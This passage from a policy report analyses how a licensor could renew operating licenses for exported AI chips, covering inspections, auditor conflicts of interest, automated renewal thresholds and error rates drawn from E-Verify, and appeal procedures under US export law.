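Quarterly operating licenses would let the licensor act sooner, and against chips already installed. If it couldn't inspect a site, it could decline to renew, and the chips would stop within 13 weeks, compared with about 17 weeks for both stages of the 2022 policy. This would be harsh on an honest operator whose government had refused the inspection. The licensor could offer licenses lasting a few weeks each while it tried to arrange the visit, perhaps with more frequent location checks. But if the refusal went on for months, it would have to either stop every licensed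 chip in the country or give up on inspecting them.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known program of this kind, which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It makes roughly 3,000 field visits a year to about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over two for each. At the same rate, the example fleet would need about 4,600 visits a year, two and a half times as many as BIS's whole program makes.

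The IAEA's inspectors often give little notice. The notice for routine inspections ranges from a day to a week, depending on the type of nuclear material, and the standard agreement lets the agency carry out some without notice. Countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency broader access, must admit inspectors to further locations with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

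A chip licensor could copy the IAEA's use of seals. Inspectors seal a container after measuring its contents, and on the next visit they may only need to check that the seal is intact. Seals on servers would not last as long, because servers have to be opened to replace failed chips. If a site replaces about 31 chips a quarter, repairs would break the seals on about a third of its 312 servers within a year. Even so, the inspector would need to open only those servers and a sample of the sealed ones.

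The IAEA's access rests on agreements that governments have signed, most of them under a treaty that nearly every country has joined. A chip licensor would start without such a treaty. But chips, unlike uranium, can cryptographically sign messages about their location, so the licensor could reserve its visits for sites where remote evidence was weak.

### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the mechanisms that Commerce could require for exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random. Rehman argues that the operator can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive unless inspections are random or come at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background and was writing about the version that a House committee passed in March 2026,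 but the June amendment also says "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

The June text sets no interval, notice period or sample size for audits, so Commerce could write a stricter regulation that requires unannounced audits with random samples. Because requirements can vary by region, Commerce could reserve surprise visits for places where the risk of diversion is high. Under Huizenga's amendment, it may also verify a chip's location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", which is broad enough to include short-notice visits by officials. The host country would still have to agree to those visits.

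Commerce could also choose to require no audits and rely on companies' own certifications. A US-headquartered company that used this option would have to show that it securely controls its chips' operation, repair and disposal. Commerce would have to propose its rules within 270 days of enactment, and the public could comment before the rules became final, so much of the argument about unannounced visits would take place during the comment period.

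The Act doesn't settle who would carry out the audits. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, writes that BIS would require exporters to build audits into the supply chain. On that reading, many of the inspectors would work for private companies.

### Private auditors and manufacturers

Private auditors could add inspection capacity quickly, and BIS already uses audits as a remedy. When Applied Materials settled a case over chipmaking equipment in 2026, it agreed to two annual audits, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. But an auditor that the operator chooses and pays has a reason not to report missing chips, because it may lose the contract to a more lenient competitor.

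A related problem arises when a company hires its own inspector. In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. A law firm owes its duty to its client, and the client can usually keep the firm's advice confidential, so Megaspeed could publish a favorable result and withhold a bad one. A licensor could rely on such a census only if the firm sent its findings to the licensor and Megaspeed at the same time, and the licensor drew the sample.

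Official visits have not settled the case either. BIS agents carried out an on-site check of Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says that US and Malaysian authorities, like Nvidia, found no evidence of illicit transfers. But the Justice Department took over the investigation after the check, and it was still open in November 2026. The government announced no charges against the company in its statement that month, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

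Manufacturers know best what an untouched chip looks like and can match its parts to factory records, but they earn revenue from the customers they would inspect. UDN reports that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips within a year. A manufacturer that found diversion would be reporting its own customer and inviting questions about the sale. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, which suggests that a manufacturer can act against a large customer, but that was a month after Commerce had asked for its sales records. Petrie sees a similar conflict of interest in the licensing design and wants reviewers without ties to chipmakers to examine it. Manufacturers could still train inspectors and supply reference photographs without making the visits themselves.

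A licensor could reduce the auditors' conflict of interest by assigning them to sites itself, paying them from license fees and changing them every few years. Its own staff could also repeat a random tenth of the auditors' visits, soon enough that little at the site had changed. An auditor who falsely passed 20 sites would have an 88% chance of having at least one of those visits repeated, compared with 10% for an auditor who falsely passed one.

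## Automating decisions and setting tolerable error rates

When a site's license is about to expire, the licensor will have the chips' signed replies, the operator's usage report and declaration, and sometimes an inspector's findings. For the example fleet, the licensor has to make 32 renewal decisions from this kind of evidence every working day. Software could make most of them, but the licensor would first have to decide which mistakes it can accept and how often.

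### Three possible outcomes

E-Verify, a much larger system, already sorts its cases in roughly the way a licensor would need to. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs this online service, which checks whether new employees may legally work in the United States. *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General, describes three possible results. If the employee's details match government records, the system confirms the employee. If they don't match, it may send the case to an official, who usually reviews it within 24 hours. If the government still can't confirm the employee, it issues a provisional refusal, which the employee can contest while continuing to work.

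A licensor could use a similar procedure, except that its software would never issue a refusal, even a provisional one.

| Outcome | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Renew automatically | Enough chips reply correctly and in time, the usage report fits the electricity records, no owner or major customer appears to be restricted, and no inspection finding is unresolved | Software |
| Refer to a person | At least one of those conditions fails, or the software can't test it | A reviewer, who can renew, ask for more evidence or propose a refusal |
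| Refuse after review | The operator has broken a specific license condition, two sources that don't depend on each other support that finding, and the reviewer has considered the operator's explanation | The reviewer and a second official |

Refusing to hand over evidence would count as breaking a condition. Otherwise an operator could avoid refusal by giving the reviewer nothing to read.

Suppose 2,496 of the 2,500 chips at a site in Johor respond correctly to a challenge from the licensing software. The software challenges the other four again the next day, and three respond. The operator has already reported the fourth as broken. The electricity bill is within 6% of the estimate, and the only new customer clears screening. The software renews the site's licenses, and no official reads the file. If 30 chips in neighboring racks had failed to respond instead, the software would have referred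 the case to an official.

Requiring officials to make every refusal would add little to the licensor's workload. If 1% of renewals ended in refusal, officials would make 80 refusals a year, each stopping 2,500 chips on average. Automating refusals would save a few days of work on each case but could halt an honest operator's data center by mistake.

Unresponsive chips, slow replies, failed firmware checks, possible matches with restricted names, high electricity bills and blocked inspections can all have innocent explanations. Each is a reason to refer a renewal to a human reviewer, but none should lead to a refusal until the reviewer has investigated.

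The best candidate for an automatic stop is a chip found where it is plainly forbidden. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips that location reports place in countries under export controls. If a chip registered in Johor answered a timing server in Hong Kong within a millisecond, it would have to be within 150 km of that server, and no network fault could explain so fast a reply. But the licensor might have recorded the wrong location for its own server, and such cases should be rare enough for an official to confirm each one the same day.

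Some referrals will still be open when the license expires. The software could then issue two more weeks of licenses to the chips that are replying correctly, so that a backlog doesn't shut down the site. The licensor would have to limit the number of extensions, or dishonest operators would benefit from answering questions slowly.

### Turning one decision into thousands of license files

A site renewal is one decision, but each chip needs its own signed file. The conversion could work like this:

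1. The decision record names the site, lists the approved device IDs and sets an allowance for each chip model. The official signs the record, or the software does if the renewal is automatic.
2. A signing server confirms that signature and sets aside any chip that hasn't passed its latest check.
3. For each remaining chip, the server looks up the last license number, picks a higher one, adds the allowance and signs the file with the licensor's private key.
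4. The operator downloads the files and loads them onto the chips.
5. A separate program compares the number of files signed with the number of chips in the decision, and stops the server if there are too many.

Petrie suggests that chip manufacturers could handle the downloads from their existing servers. The regulator would then need less equipment, and a manufacturer couldn't approve a license by accident because it wouldn't have the signing key.

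The last step matters because a signing server processes bad instructions as quickly as good ones. At 100 files a second, it would license every chip at an average site in 25 seconds, including any added to the list improperly. Requiring two officials to sign the decision record for the largest sites would be a precaution that takes little effort.

#### How web certificates compare

Signing at this scale is already routine on the web. A website's certificate is a small signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the domain name the user asked for. Like an operating license, it expires and the owner has to replace it. Let's Encrypt, the world's largest issuer, provides these certificates automatically and for free. According to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs it, Let's Encrypt first issued a million certificates in one day in September 2018. It passed ten million in a day in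 September 2025 and was often issuing that many daily by the end of the year.

Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates a day, or about 116 a second. At that rate, it could sign a year's 20 million quarterly licenses for the example fleet in two days. If each license lasted 6.8 days, the fleet would need 270 million a year, which would take 27 days to sign.

Let's Encrypt can issue so many certificates because it checks only one simple fact, whether the applicant controls the domain name. Its server sends the applicant's software a random code, which the software must put at a particular address on the website or in the domain's public records. If the server then finds the code there, the applicant controls the domain. The exchange can take seconds, and an honest applicant who makes a mistake can fix it and try again.

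The licensor can't verify end users by checking for a code posted in a public place, because a Chinese company that secretly rents chips through a Singapore firm won't post one. To find the company, the licensor would have to search ownership records, contracts and payment records, some of which may be deliberately misleading.

Let's Encrypt also doesn't have to check who the applicant is or what the website is for. Giving a certificate to a fraudster's fake shop isn't a mistake, because the fraudster does control the domain. A licensor that renewed a smuggler's chips because the smuggler controlled them would have failed at its main task. The closest equivalent to the domain check is challenging a chip with a random number. That part of a renewal could be as fast as issuing a web certificate, but checking the end user would take longer.

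Automatic issuers also break down. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates because of a problem with one of the certificates that link its new signing keys to its older ones, according to status messages in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. It resumed after switching back to an older root certificate. Website owners usually replace certificates well before they expire, so a short interruption does little harm. Chip operators would need a similar margin, which Petrie's design could provide by letting a chip store several licenses. But spare licenses would also keep a diverted chip running longer, so the margin should probably be days rather than months.

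### How many failed chips to tolerate

The conditions for automatic renewal require "enough" chips to reply, which the licensor would have to turn into a number. Suppose each honest chip has a 0.1% chance of failing its check by accident. An average site then has 2.5 false failures per renewal (2,500 × 0.001). The chance that it has none is:

0.999<sup>2,500</sup> ≈ 8%

If the licensor referred every site with even one failure, it would therefore refer about 92% of renewals from operators who had done nothing wrong. Tolerating a few failures reduces this quickly. The chance of exactly k accidental failures is close to:

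e<sup>−2.5</sup> × 2.5<sup>k</sup> ÷ k!

Adding up these chances gives the share of honest sites that exceed each limit.

| Failures tolerated per site | Honest renewals referred | Referrals a year | Most missing chips that could pass across 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 7,340 | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 5,700 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 24% | 1,940 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 4% | 340 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 34 | 14,000 |

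Tolerating seven failures per site would spare reviewers thousands of cases, but up to 14,000 missing chips could go unnoticed if every site were missing seven and had no accidental failures. A single accidental failure at such a site would bring the total to eight and trigger a referral, which has a 92% chance of happening each quarter. If an operator removed only three chips from a site, the chance of referral would fall to 11% each quarter, or 37% over a year. All 400 operators are also unlikely to smuggle at once. If one of the five largest spread its 710,000 chips over average-sized sites, it could remove about 2,000 without exceeding the limit.

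The licensor can reduce the risk further by withholding the new license file from any chip that fails, even when it renews the site. This would barely affect an honest operator, because a broken chip can't use a license anyway and a chip behind a faulty switch would get its file as soon as it replied. About 5,000 chips across the fleet would be waiting for files after each round of renewals. A missing chip would also go without a new file, and would stop running when its old license expired. The tolerance would then affect only which sites a reviewer investigates.

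The licensor should also keep a record of which chips failed. If accidental failures are random, a compliant chip has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in two successive quarters, so only about five chips in the fleet would do so. A missing chip would fail every time. Some compliant chips have permanent faults, but the operator should have reported and replaced those.

#### When failures come in groups

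These calculations assume that chips fail one at a time, which often isn't true. If a server holds eight chips and its power supply fails, all eight go silent together, and the site exceeds a tolerance of seven. Suppose the 0.1% failure rate comes entirely from whole servers failing. An average site has about 312 servers, so the chance that at least one is down is 27%. The rule meant to refer 0.4% of honest renewals would then refer 27%, or more than 2,000 a year. A licensor could avoid this by measuring how failures occur and then counting failed servers instead of failed chips.

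Failure rates also differ between sites. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 sites have poor connections and a false-failure rate of 1%. Each would average 25 false failures and almost always exceed the limit. Those 100 sites would produce about 400 referrals a year, compared with about 32 from the other 1,900. A separate tolerance for sites with poor connections would reduce these referrals but give smugglers a reason to choose such sites. A nearby timing server would be a better solution if the connections were causing slow replies.

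### Why many alarms would be false

When a chip fails its check, the chance that it has been diverted depends partly on how common diversion is. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of the fleet's 5 million chips, and the check catches 95% of them. The check would raise 9,500 true alarms, and the number of false alarms would depend on how often the other 4,990,000 chips fail it.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
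|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 499 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 4,990 | 66% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,900 | 16% |

If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest chips, five out of six of its alarms would be false, because honest chips far outnumber diverted ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it gets worse as licensing deters diversion. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a drop in diverted chips from 10,000 to 1,000 would reduce the share of alarms that are true from 66% to 16%.

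False alarms are much less of a problem when the diverted chips come from a few sites. If the 10,000 chips were the entire contents of four average sites, each of those sites would have about 2,375 alarms, while a site with no diverted chips would have two or three. False alarms still make it hard to find a smuggler who takes a few chips from each of many sites.

How sure the licensor should be before it stops a chip depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let H be the harm of stopping an honest chip (a wrong refusal) and L the harm of leaving a diverted one running (a wrong renewal). If the licensor had to decide on the evidence it already had, it should stop the chip when the probability of diversion is greater than:

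H ÷ (H + L)

If a government thought that leaving a diverted chip running was four times as bad as stopping an honest one, it would be justified in stopping a chip when the probability of diversion was above 20%. An alarm that is right 66% of the time would meet that threshold, but one that is right 16% of the time would not. The government would have to choose the ratio, because it can't be derived from the technology. But the licensor rarely has to decide at once. It can refer the case and gather more evidence, which usually does less harm than either mistake.

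When a decision covers a whole site, H includes every honest chip there. At a site with 2,500 chips, ten missing chips might justify withholding ten licenses and sending an inspector, but they would rarely justify stopping the other 2,490.

### When a second check helps

A licensor can reduce false alarms by acting only when a chip fails two checks. At the 1% false-alarm rate, if the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes have unrelated causes, false alarms would fall from 49,900 to 499. True alarms would fall only from 9,500 to 9,025, so about 95% of the remaining alarms would be true.

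If both checks fail for the same reason, the second adds no information. A site's slow connection, for example, will probably delay the second reply as much as the first. Suppose half of the false alarms have lasting causes like this and the rest are random. Repeating the check would remove nearly all the random ones, but about 25,000 false alarms would remain, and only a little over a quarter of the remaining alarms would be true.

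The licensor should choose a second check that depends on different equipment and different people. For example, the power company's meter doesn't depend on the network, and an inspector can use a laptop instead of relying on the operator's server. A second document from the same operator, such as an invoice, is much weaker, because somebody who falsified the declaration could falsify the invoice to match.

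#### Faults that affect a whole region

A shared fault can also make thousands of compliant chips fail at once. If a damaged undersea cable slowed the replies from 200 average sites, 500,000 chips would fail their location checks. Even without automatic refusals, reviewers would receive 200 cases in one day, equal to more than six days of renewals for the entire fleet.

Both of E-Verify's faults in the spring of 2025 affected particular groups of employees. According to E-Verify, one involved cases created between 23 and 26 March for employees who had presented either of two immigration documents. The other involved employees whose details hadn't matched Social Security records. Some went to a Social Security office to correct the problem, but the system may have issued a final refusal anyway. E-Verify's *Alert* (2025) told employers to submit new cases for anyone refused after a referral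 between 9 April and 5 May, and not to fire anyone because of the faulty result.

A licensor's software should detect when chips belonging to many unrelated operators start failing in the same hour, because the most likely cause is a fault in a network, a database or the licensor's own equipment. The software should then stop treating those failures as evidence against the operators, extend their licenses by a few days and alert an engineer. A smuggler could try to hide missing chips behind a real outage, so the licensor should challenge every affected chip again once the fault is fixed.

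A fault can also produce approvals. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that when E-Verify's requests to check driver's licenses timed out or returned an error, the system approved the employee without the check. It did this for about 613,000 people in fiscal 2019, and nobody noticed for at least a year. Most of them may well have had the right to work, but the system hadn't confirmed that their licenses existed. A licensor's programmers would have to decide what happens when a database doesn't respond. Referring the application to a reviewer is safer than approving or refusing it, provided a long outage doesn't give reviewers more cases than they can handle.

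The licensor should also test the capacity of the databases it relies on but doesn't run. In 2019 USCIS confirmed that its own equipment could handle 1,040 E-Verify queries a minute, but it didn't know whether its partners' systems could do the same. The Social Security Administration had last tested its system's capacity in 2014. A chip licensor would similarly depend on the manufacturers' attestation servers, particularly if many licenses expired on the same day.

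### Measured error rates at E-Verify

E-Verify offers some of the best evidence on how often a large automated approval system makes mistakes, though much of it is old. In fiscal 2024, the system checked 43.5 million new employees and confirmed 98.3% of them automatically. Another 0.17%, or about 72,000 people, were confirmed after an initial mismatch. Jenks (2025) quotes these government figures in *E-Verify*, her testimony for a group that wants the system to be compulsory. For the first half of fiscal 2025, she gives rates of 97.8% for automatic confirmations and 0.19% for confirmations after a mismatch.

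These figures don't show how often a person reviewed a case. According to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat, the 98.3% includes confirmations that arrived within 24 hours, which is also how long a manual review usually takes, so the share that software approved alone could be lower. If 1.7% of the example fleet's renewals were not approved automatically, officials would receive about 136 cases a year. The actual number would probably be higher, because a site renewal requires checking far more facts than confirming one person's right to work.

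The figures also don't show how many decisions were correct. About 415,000 of the 2024 cases were unresolved or still in process, and nearly 235,000 employees didn't contest their mismatch. According to Jenks, employees who don't contest a mismatch are generally unauthorized. But some employers never tell workers about the mismatch, so a worker's silence isn't reliable evidence of that.

#### Wrong refusals

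USCIS hired the research firm Westat to measure E-Verify's accuracy. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) analyzed the records of 8.2 million cases from fiscal 2009, along with interviews and agency documents. Of the workers whom E-Verify eventually confirmed as allowed to work, 0.3% had first received a mismatch. Westat also estimated that about 6% of final refusals went to people who were allowed to work.

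An error rate depends on whether wrong refusals are divided by all cases or only by refusals. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* reports about 191,000 final refusals, of which 176,000 were correct. The other 15,000 are nearly 8% of final refusals, though the same document gives the share as 6%. Either way, wrong refusals were less than 0.2% of all cases but at least one in 17 of the final refusals. A licensor could therefore truthfully publish a tiny error rate even if a substantial share of the operators it shut down were innocent.

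Westat used a statistical model to estimate how many refused workers were authorized to work, rather than investigating each case, and warned that the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's assumptions. The data are 17 years old, and USCIS has since added passport, driver's license and other records to the system. Testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats in late 2025 still relied on the 2012 report for its error rates.

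The average also hid large differences between groups. The rate of mistaken first mismatches was 0.2% for US citizens, 0.7% for permanent residents and 4.2% for other noncitizens with the right to work. Immigration status can change several times, and some government databases took weeks to update. Similarly, in a chip register, an operator that often replaced or moved its chips would fail more checks, even if it reported every change on time, than one that kept the same chips in the same racks all year. A licensor should therefore publish error rates by country, chip model and size of operator, as well as the average.

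Human review seems to have made refusals more accurate. Among cases referred by Social Security, final refusals were right 90% of the time when a USCIS employee had reviewed the case before the first mismatch notice went out, and 58% of the time without that review. Westat didn't assign cases to review at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The gap is still large enough to support having a person review a case before the operator is sent an adverse notice.

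#### Wrong approvals

E-Verify was much worse at rejecting unauthorized workers than at clearing authorized ones. Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* (2019) reports that Westat's December 2009 evaluation estimated that the system failed to reject 54% of unauthorized workers. It rejected fewer than 1% of authorized workers, and only 4.1% of its results were wrong overall.

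According to the Immigration Policy Center, an advocacy group, unauthorized workers whom the system approved made up 3.3% of all cases, and authorized workers whom it flagged made up about 0.7%. Since the 3.3% is about 54% of all unauthorized workers, roughly 61 of every 1,000 workers must have been unauthorized. The system approved 33 of them and flagged 28, along with about seven authorized workers. It was therefore right 96% of the time even though it approved more than half of the unauthorized workers.

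The 54% is a rough estimate. Nobody knew each worker's true status, so Westat calculated the inaccuracy rates in its 2009 evaluation of E-Verify under several assumptions. But overall accuracy would be just as misleading for chip renewals. If 1% of renewals deserved refusal, an office that approved everything would be 99% accurate.

In a 2009 study, USCIS attributed nearly 90% of the wrong approvals to some kind of identity fraud. Most involved borrowed or stolen identities, so the documents matched the government's records. A licensor would have the same weakness if a front company with a clean record applied on behalf of a restricted one. More accurate name matching wouldn't help, because the name would be genuine.

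#### How workload can change the standard

When E-Verify can't find a noncitizen's immigration documents, it calculates a score from 0 to 99% for how well the person's details match other records. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, USCIS first planned to approve people who scored at least 70%, but lowered the threshold to 50% because managers wanted fewer manual cases. The auditors found no policy document that recorded where the 50% came from.

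The software then failed to apply even the lower threshold. Over about six months, it approved 2,917 people who had scored below 50%, more than 2,700 of whom had scored zero. USCIS didn't notice at the time and couldn't later identify the exact cause.

A chip licensor would be tempted to tolerate more failures in order to reduce referrals. Raising the tolerance from three failures to seven would remove about 1,900 referrals a year, and the extra missing chips wouldn't show up in any performance report. The licensor should record every change to a threshold, along with the reason, the official who approved it and the expected effect on both kinds of error. It should also run a simple daily test for approvals the rules don't allow.

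### Firearm background checks

The FBI's background check system for gun buyers processes a similar volume. It ran 25.05 million checks in 2025, down from 26.8 million in 2024 and a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). So the system can handle large swings in demand, but these totals don't measure how many results were wrong or how many checks needed human review.

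The FBI's background check on gun buyers also has three outcomes. The FBI can tell the dealer to proceed, deny the sale, or delay it for further research. If the FBI hasn't answered within three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer complete the sale. In 2015, the man who later killed nine people at a church in Charleston bought his gun after such a delay, and the FBI's director acknowledged that a complete check would have blocked the sale.

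Under the gun law, an unfinished check usually ends in approval, whereas an operating license that nobody renews ends in a shutdown. Short extensions would be a compromise. The example site in Johor could keep running while a reviewer looked into its 30 silent chips, but those chips wouldn't receive new licenses, and the site's extensions would run out if the operator couldn't explain why they were silent.

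### Auditing approved renewals

An operator whose site stops after a refused renewal will call the licensor within hours, but nobody will complain about an undeserved renewal. The licensor would therefore learn from complaints about many of its wrong refusals but almost none of its wrong renewals. If it adjusted its rules only in response to complaints, it would keep making them more lenient.

USCIS's figures had a similar gap. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that the accuracy rate for final refusals covers only the workers E-Verify rejected, not those it confirmed. To measure wrong renewals, the licensor would have to investigate a random sample of approved sites as thoroughly as if it suspected them, because repeating the software's checks would only repeat its mistakes. Auditors would visit each site, check the chips, trace the owners and read the major customers' contracts and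 bank records.

The audit sample must include sites with perfect records, because a skilled smuggler's records would look perfect. The earlier inspection plan's 200 random inspections a year could serve as these audits if inspectors also examined customers and ownership.

If auditors examine n random renewals and find nothing wrong, the licensor can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong renewals is below about 3 ÷ n. After 200 clean audits, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 120 of the year's 8,000 renewals. After 400, the limit would be 0.75%, or 60 renewals.

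Suppose instead that eight of 400 audits find a site that shouldn't have passed. The best estimate is then that 2% of renewals are wrong, or 160 a year. With a sample this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 310. That's too imprecise to detect a slight improvement from one year to the next, but good enough to distinguish a small problem from a serious one.

The estimate also depends on how much the auditors can detect. If they recognize only half of the front companies they meet, the real rate of that kind of fraud is about twice the measured rate. The licensor could test both the auditors and its software by planting cases with known answers. For example, a cooperative operator might move 20 chips to another city without reporting it, or declare an invented customer whose owner is on a restricted list. The licensor could then replace the assumed 95% detection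 rate with the share of planted cases caught, at least for the tricks that the testers had thought of.

A licensor might audit large sites more often, since a wrong renewal there keeps more chips running. It could audit half of the renewals at the largest sites and 2% of the rest, then count each wrong renewal found at a large site as two and each one elsewhere as 50. Without these weights, the large sites would count too heavily in the estimated error rate.

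Audits need to continue for as long as the scheme runs, because software, operators and smugglers all change. USCIS did a one-time review of E-Verify's results in 2019, but the review didn't cover errors in the matching score. The inspector general recommended a formal accuracy test at least yearly, and USCIS agreed. A licensor that renewed every quarter could spread its audits across the year, so that auditors might catch a faulty January software update before the April renewals.

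## Giving notice, correcting mistakes and hearing appeals

If the licensor wrongly refused a renewal, the data center operator would need a quick reversal. It would already have paid for its chips and promised their computing power to customers, so its revenue would stop while its rent and loan payments continued. By contrast, an exporter that fails to get a license still has its goods and can often sell them to somebody else.

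Suppose the average site in the example fleet rents out all 2,500 of its chips at $2.50 an hour each. A shutdown would cost it $150,000 a day. If an appeal took 90 days, the operator would lose $13.5 million even if it won, and some of its customers would have left for good.

In the CSIS survey, 62% of exporters said slow license reviews had damaged relationships with existing customers, and 12% reported late penalties. Those firms were waiting to deliver something new, whereas an operator whose license had lapsed would be cutting off a service its customers were already using.

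### Three remedies at different speeds

Most disputes would probably begin with a faulty record, such as a wrong digit in a 48-digit device ID, or a repair that the operator reported but that never reached the register. The licensor should correct such errors within hours. The operator would see online which chips had failed which check, and send the corrected number or missing document. The software would then challenge the chips again and, if they passed, issue their licenses the same day. An official would review the case only if an operator kept correcting the same entries.

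A person needs to review any dispute over what the evidence means. For example, if a site's electricity bill is too high and the operator blames web servers on the same meter, an official who took no part in the first decision should read the file and the operator's reply. The review could take about five working days.

A formal appeal would take weeks, because both sides would submit evidence and the official hearing it would have to give written reasons. It suits disputes that a second reading can't settle, such as whether an operator lied or whether the computing power of two unrelated Chinese customers should be counted together. The official hearing the appeal should work outside the licensing office, so nobody has to overrule their own manager.

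### The present US procedure

Export licensing has versions of the second and third remedies, but they are much slower. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on license applications, sets a deadline for each stage at which government agencies can disagree:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS reviews the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
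| The chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency that disagrees can escalate | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency can escalate | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency can appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, which is BIS's limit. The applicant can give the Operating Committee information in person, but only an agency can escalate the case. An agency that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

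If BIS decides to deny the application, it must notify the applicant within five days. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, the name of an official to contact and the availability of an appeal. It also gives the specific reasons, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS tells the applicant that it has changed its decision.

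The applicant then has another 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. Under BIS's *Part 756*, the Under Secretary can pass the case to another BIS official and grant or refuse a hearing, which normally takes place in Washington. The applicant must receive a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time", but the regulation doesn't give a number of days. The denial remains in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

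#### Review by the courts

The Under Secretary's decision is final, and applicants have little recourse in court. People who want a US court to overturn an agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges reject arbitrary or unlawful decisions. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control work from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review.

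An older export statute had a similar exemption. In 1991 ACUS, the federal government's advisory body on administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable". After the statute lapsed, the government continued the controls under emergency powers. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, found that the APA applied to them, but the 2018 Act ended that basis for review. An American operator could still argue that a refusal violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave Commerce, but those claims are harder to win than showing that an official reasoned badly.

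The exemption also removes a protection for renewals. Under section 558 of the APA, if a company applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license doesn't expire until the agency decides. A renewal scheme based on the 2018 Act would lack this rule unless Congress or the licensor added it.

#### Which parts suit renewals

The contents of BIS's notice would suit renewals well, especially the description of changes that would lead to approval. For example, a licensor might offer to renew a site's licenses once the operator disconnected one customer. The rule that treats an agency's silence as no objection would also help, if the agency had days to answer instead of a month.

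The applicant's deadlines are much too long for a quarterly license. Up to 90 days can pass between the notice and the last day to file an appeal, which is nearly the license's full term. Pauses in BIS's official clock also wouldn't stop the countdown in a chip.

BIS can revoke any export license without notice. A licensor would need a similar power for emergencies, such as a chip that replies from a prohibited country. Because the licensor would act before hearing the operator's side, it should give its reasons the same day and reconsider the decision within a few days.

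### How the US withdrew permission from chip plants in China

In 2025 the US withdrew "validated end user" status from several foreign-owned chip plants in China. The status had let them receive American chipmaking equipment without a license for each shipment. On 29 August, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the status from Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK Hynix, including a former Intel business in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. It published the rule on 2 September, and the change took effect 120 days later, on 31 December. US officials separately told the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that its plant in Nanjing would also lose the status, according to Fortune (2025).

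BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) doesn't accuse any of the companies of misconduct. The only reason it gives for removing them is that a committee of several departments decided to. BIS didn't have to ask for comments first because of the exemption in the 2018 Act. BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year.

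BIS gave its policy reason in a press statement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). No American-owned plant had the privilege, so BIS considered it unfair to US companies. BIS intended to grant licenses to keep the existing plants operating, but not to expand or upgrade them.

The appeal procedure in Part 756 doesn't appear to cover the revocation, because the revocation amended a regulation. A licensor could avoid appeals in the same way, by removing a site from a published list instead of refusing to renew its license, so a statute should give the operator the same right of appeal in both cases. An appeal is most useful to an operator accused of losing chips, who can dispute the facts, while an operator affected by a change of policy mainly needs time to adjust.

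The Korean companies found 120 days barely enough, even though it was about twice BIS's average review time. Their replacement licenses came one day before the old status expired, according to Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. The licenses covered only 2026, under a new system of annual approval described in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC also received an annual license, which would keep its existing production lines running, according to DigiTimes.

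In November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its license for 2027. Commerce had also neither approved nor formally denied the company's request to install equipment in empty space at Dalian, despite nearly ten meetings since late August, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. Without a denial, the company had nothing to appeal. If a license expires before a decision on its renewal, a renewal scheme should therefore treat the expiry as a refusal that the operator can appeal.

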